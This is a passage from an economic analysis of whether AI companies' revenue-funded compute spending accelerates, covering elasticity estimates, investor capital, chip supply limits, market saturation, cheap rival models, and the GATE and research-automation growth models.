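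The company could reasonably estimate that $14 billion from its own sales records. It could look at how spending changed among customers who couldn't switch to the new model for a few months, perhaps because their security teams had not yet approved it. Such customers may be unusually cautious, so the estimate would be imperfect, but far better than any available to outsiders.

The estimate also needs separate figures for training and serving compute, in physical units as well as dollars. Serving compute mostly reflects how much a company sold, while training compute is closer to the cause we want to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own. Shares alone would not be enough, because research could stay at 60 per cent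 of compute whether the total doubled or grew tenfold.

Accidents could also help estimate the elasticity. If a fire or a late delivery of electrical transformers delays a data centre, the company gets less compute for reasons unrelated to demand. A drop in sales within weeks would measure the value of serving capacity. The effect on training would appear only after the next model went on sale, perhaps a year later, and only if the company had not protected its most important training run by taking chips from other work, as it would be tempted to do.

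## Checking what changes the elasticity as the loop grows

Even a perfect estimate of ε would describe the loop only at its present size. A company that grows a hundredfold will buy a much larger share of the world's chips, run out of eager customers and need far more money from investors, so a loop that accelerates today may slow down later.

The effect of a change depends on whether it alters ε, *h* or only the starting level in the rule *G*(next) = *h* × *G*^ε. A self-funded company with ε = 0.6 and *h* = 2.5 increases its spending about tenfold per generation. If ε falls to 0.5, the long-run rise is only 6.3-fold, and if *h* falls to 2 instead, it is 5.7-fold. If the company loses half its revenue at every level of compute, only its starting level changes. Its next rise is about fivefold, and later ones climb back towards tenfold.

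### Outside capital

Investors let a company buy more compute than its revenue would pay for. Their money raises the starting level without changing ε or *h*, and it can keep compute growing after revenue has fallen behind, but the sums needed become very large. Suppose a company has $100 billion of revenue and spends all of it on compute. If its compute spending then triples every year while its revenue doubles, investors must supply $100 billion in the first year, $500 billion in the second and $1,900 billion in the third. The third payment is about twice what the world will spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026, going by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

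With commitments of roughly $900 billion, Anthropic is betting on future revenue of this kind. If the payments fell evenly over eight years, which is only a guess, Anthropic would pay about $112 billion a year. Compute took 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To keep that share, the company would need revenue of about $190 billion a year, 2.8 times its third-quarter pace. That seems reachable for a company whose revenue has just risen twelvefold in a year, but it would leave no money for a further tenfold step.

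The cloud companies that build the data centres have made a similar bet. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several independent estimates of what these companies must earn to justify their spending. The estimates range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in additional annual AI revenue by 2030, or five to six times the present level. Revenue would have to grow 50 to 57 per cent a year for four years, well below the recent growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bernstein and Cummings still call AI a bubble. Cummings expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not on that schedule.

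They also point out that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, more than twice Uber's rate of loss in 2016. The Anthropic figure is now out of date, since its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

Investors may wait a long time for revenue even if the technology works. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei's guess that trillions in revenue could arrive one or two years after AI reaches the level of "a country of geniuses", or conceivably five. A company that tripled its compute every year while it waited would have 3 times as much after one year and 243 times as much after five.

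Outside capital can also make a loop look stronger than it is. Suppose growth impresses investors so much that each 1 per cent increase in revenue raises the compute budget by 1.2 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues assume. A loop with ε = 0.9 then has a strength of 1.08 and accelerates, until revenue falls short of investors' expectations and they withdraw. This would show up in the ratio of compute spending to revenue, which keeps rising when investors drive the growth.

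### The supply of compute

In the simple loop, a company can buy any amount of compute at a fixed price. This is a fair assumption for a small buyer, which the leading AI companies still more or less were at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI chips, weighted by computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and recommendation systems for posts and adverts.

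OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. In a deliberately naive example from Epoch AI, the two together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as total production.

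To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would then need the whole industry's compute to quadruple too. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, world spending on AI hardware would have to rise 2.9-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $23 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly when the companies can no longer outgrow the industry, since even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years, but compute would grow more slowly.

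Prices would rise long before the companies used every chip. Suppose that each doubling of a company's yearly purchases raises the price it pays by 20 per cent. Doubling its purchases then costs 2.4 times as much, so the compute it buys rises only as the 0.79 power of its spending. Revenue responds to physical compute as before, but ε is a fifth lower when measured against spending. The loop therefore accelerates only if ε measured against physical compute is above 1.26. If rental prices rise for everyone regardless of how much one company buys, the increase lowers *h* rather than ε.

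Some of this had begun by May 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from xAI, a rival. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which lengthens the generation time without changing ε.

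### The size of the market

Amodei points out that compute can't triple every year in an economy growing by 10 to 20 per cent. At the threefold yearly growth he described to Patel, the industry would build perhaps 300 gigawatts of data centres in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the 2029 capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. This is more than the revenue needed a year later on Bernstein and Cummings's estimates. Two more years of tripling would raise the cost to between $27 trillion and $40 trillion a year, and even the lower figure is more than a fifth of today's world output.

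Faster economic growth hardly postpones the limit. Even if the economy grew by 15 per cent a year, the revenue in You and Bye's extrapolation would match the size of the economy after about seven years instead of six.

The elasticity would fall well before then. If revenue follows a standard S-shaped curve towards a maximum set by the size of the market, ε equals its original value multiplied by the fraction of the market still unfilled. An ε that starts at 1.3 drops below 1 once revenue reaches 23 per cent of the market, and even one that starts at 1.8, the naive figure for Anthropic, does so at 44 per cent.

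Patel puts the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. If AI companies could in principle collect all of that, a loop with a starting elasticity of 1.3 would accelerate until revenue reached about $11.5 trillion. But at any one time companies sell AI for only some kinds of work. If the market for coding agents were worth $1 trillion a year (an invented figure), the loop would begin to slow at $230 billion, less than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by October 2026. It could speed up again if a better model opened another market.

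*h* also falls as the market fills, because fewer people remain who haven't yet adopted what existing models can do. This would probably appear first in the oldest products, with coding revenue flattening while revenue from newer uses still grew. The slowdown might not show in total revenue for several quarters. Bernstein and Cummings report that some firms have started to cut back on AI spending, but a firm could do so either because it has bought all the AI it can use or because it has found a cheaper supplier.

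### Cheap rival models

As Patel told Amodei, a company's margin depends on how good the alternative is. The alternative is increasingly a cheap or open-weight model. The papers on "meek models" found that whether such models ever catch up depends on how capability is measured. But they can reduce a leader's revenue without catching up, because customers will pay only for the difference.

Suppose a model is worth the square root of its training compute, and a rival model is free. If the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10, the leader's model is worth 10 and the rival's about 3.2. The leader can charge only the difference, about 6.8.

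- If the leader increases its compute tenfold and the rival does the same, the leader can charge 21.6. Its revenue is always about a third lower than without the rival, but ε is still 0.5.
- If the leader increases its compute tenfold and the rival stands still, the leader can charge 28.5. Its ε is 0.62.
- If the leader stands still and the rival doubles its compute, the leader can charge only 5.5. Its *h* is 0.81.

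Cheap rivals thus lower the starting level and *h*, but they can raise a single company's ε by giving it a stronger reason to spend, since it now loses much more if it doesn't improve. A high ε measured at one company may therefore reflect fierce competition rather than a healthy loop. Across the industry, ε falls only if customers stop noticing the difference between the best model and a cheap one.

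There is still little evidence of switching. Bernstein and Cummings give the example of AT&T, which has moved more of its work to open-source models, and Epoch AI thinks demand for open-weight models may be surging. An open model is free to download, but customers still have to pay for the compute that runs it, so they save less than the free download suggests. Anthropic's gross margin of 85 per cent in the first half of 2026 suggests that rivals had not yet pushed its prices close to cost. A margin that fell while usage held steady would be a better warning of such pressure than the loss of any single customer.

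If many customers left, outside capital might disappear at the same time. Bernstein and Cummings note that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised large sums from cloud companies and the chipmaker Nvidia. These backers would lose some compute sales, and their shares in the two companies would fall in value. A fall in *h* could therefore lower the starting level too.

### GATE and the decision to invest

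Two larger models contain the revenue-funded compute loop and let some of these quantities change as it grows. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole world economy and replaces the fixed reinvestment share with an imaginary planner's decision. The planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, chip research, algorithm research, and ordinary capital such as buildings. It chooses the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so investment in AI depends on what that investment will later produce.

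The investment adds to a stock of effective compute. A better algorithm improves every chip at once, while a better chip design improves only new purchases. The stock loses about 30 per cent of its value a year as chips fail or become obsolete. At that rate, the company described earlier, with ε = 0.6 and a threefold starting pace, stops growing at 47 times its original compute. If the loss rate were 20 per cent, it would stop at 107 times.

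In GATE, capability is the share of human work tasks that AI can do. This share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is again log-linear scaling. The economic gain from each increase in the share depends on how the tasks combine. In GATE they are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

To see the effect in an extreme case, suppose AI can do 20 per cent of tasks today and each tenfold increase in compute adds another 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, there is plenty of compute to run the automated ones, and workers move freely to the rest. The last column shows how much work gets done relative to an economy without AI, which is set at 1.00.

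| Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Work done |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.67 |
| 100 | 60% | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5.00 |

The three steps multiply the work done by 1.33, 1.5 and 2. This is the upward bend that Altman claimed for the value of intelligence, and it occurs here because the same number of workers move into fewer and fewer remaining tasks. Yet the elasticity of work with respect to compute is only 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30. If workers can't change tasks, which is GATE's other setting, the work done stays at 1.00 until AI can do everything. An AI company's revenue could rise faster than the work done, because that revenue starts as a small part of the economy.

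The bend ends once AI can do every task, because output then grows in proportion to the stock of compute and other capital together. Ignoring further improvements in chips and algorithms, the loop's elasticity is then ε = 1, or slightly less if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. So on GATE's assumptions, the elasticity could be low today and higher during the last stages of automation.

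In GATE, the planner also pays more per chip the faster the stock grows, with an exponent that Epoch AI sets above 2. If that exponent is 3 and the formula's other parameter is 1, each chip costs 2.3 times its ordinary price when chips are added at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock. Adding them three times as fast raises the price per chip to 7 times the ordinary price, so the total bill is nine times as large. The extra cost depends on how fast the stock grows and not on its size, so the dividing line stays at ε = 1, but growth accelerates much more slowly when ε is above 1. With these costs in the simple loop, an ε of 1.3 behaves roughly like one of 1.1 to 1.2.

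GATE's best-known result is that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, about 25 times what it spends now. Epoch AI calls this dubious. The planner in the standard version knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, whereas real investors are more likely to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. An optional version of GATE makes the planner uncertain about the compute required, which generally leads it to invest less or later. The figure is a poor forecast, but it shows that a rational investor could spend many times current revenue, and that today's ε can't be inferred from such spending.

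### Adding research to the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues, adds several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software might speed up chip design, and better chips might speed up software research. Each sector has diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. Technological feedback counters this when progress in one sector raises research productivity in others, and economic feedback does so when higher output funds more research. Growth accelerates if together they outweigh the diminishing returns.

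Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI and obtain three loops whose strengths add up. The first is the revenue-funded compute loop, whose strength is ε when algorithms stay fixed. In the second, better AI helps researchers improve algorithms, which makes better AI. The third combines the two. Revenue pays for compute, which researchers use in experiments to improve algorithms. Under the simple rule, those improvements count as background growth, although the company's own spending caused part of them.

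The table gives an example with invented elasticities. In the first column of figures, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms slows their further percentage growth by 1.5 per cent if research effort stays the same. In the second, the same improvement slows that growth by 1 per cent.

| Loop | Ideas get harder to find quickly | Ideas get harder to find more slowly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue pays for training compute (ε) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
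| AI helps with research | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.96 | 1.14 |

Growth slows in the first case and speeds up in the second, although ε is 0.60 in both. An outsider who measured only how revenue responds to training compute could not tell the two cases apart.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if tasks were automated fast enough. Ord's point about generation times is a strong objection to infinite growth, but a weaker one to several years of accelerating growth.

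Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop in which AI helps with research would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual increase since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent per point. The loop therefore has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, and the two loops that involve revenue would have to supply the other 0.4. If this is right, growth might still accelerate even with ε well below 1.

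The 0.4 is only a rough guide, because the 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the return has been rising. They also expect economic loops to work more slowly than research loops. An improved algorithm can be used in the next experiment within days, while it may take a year or two to turn the revenue from a better model into a working data centre.
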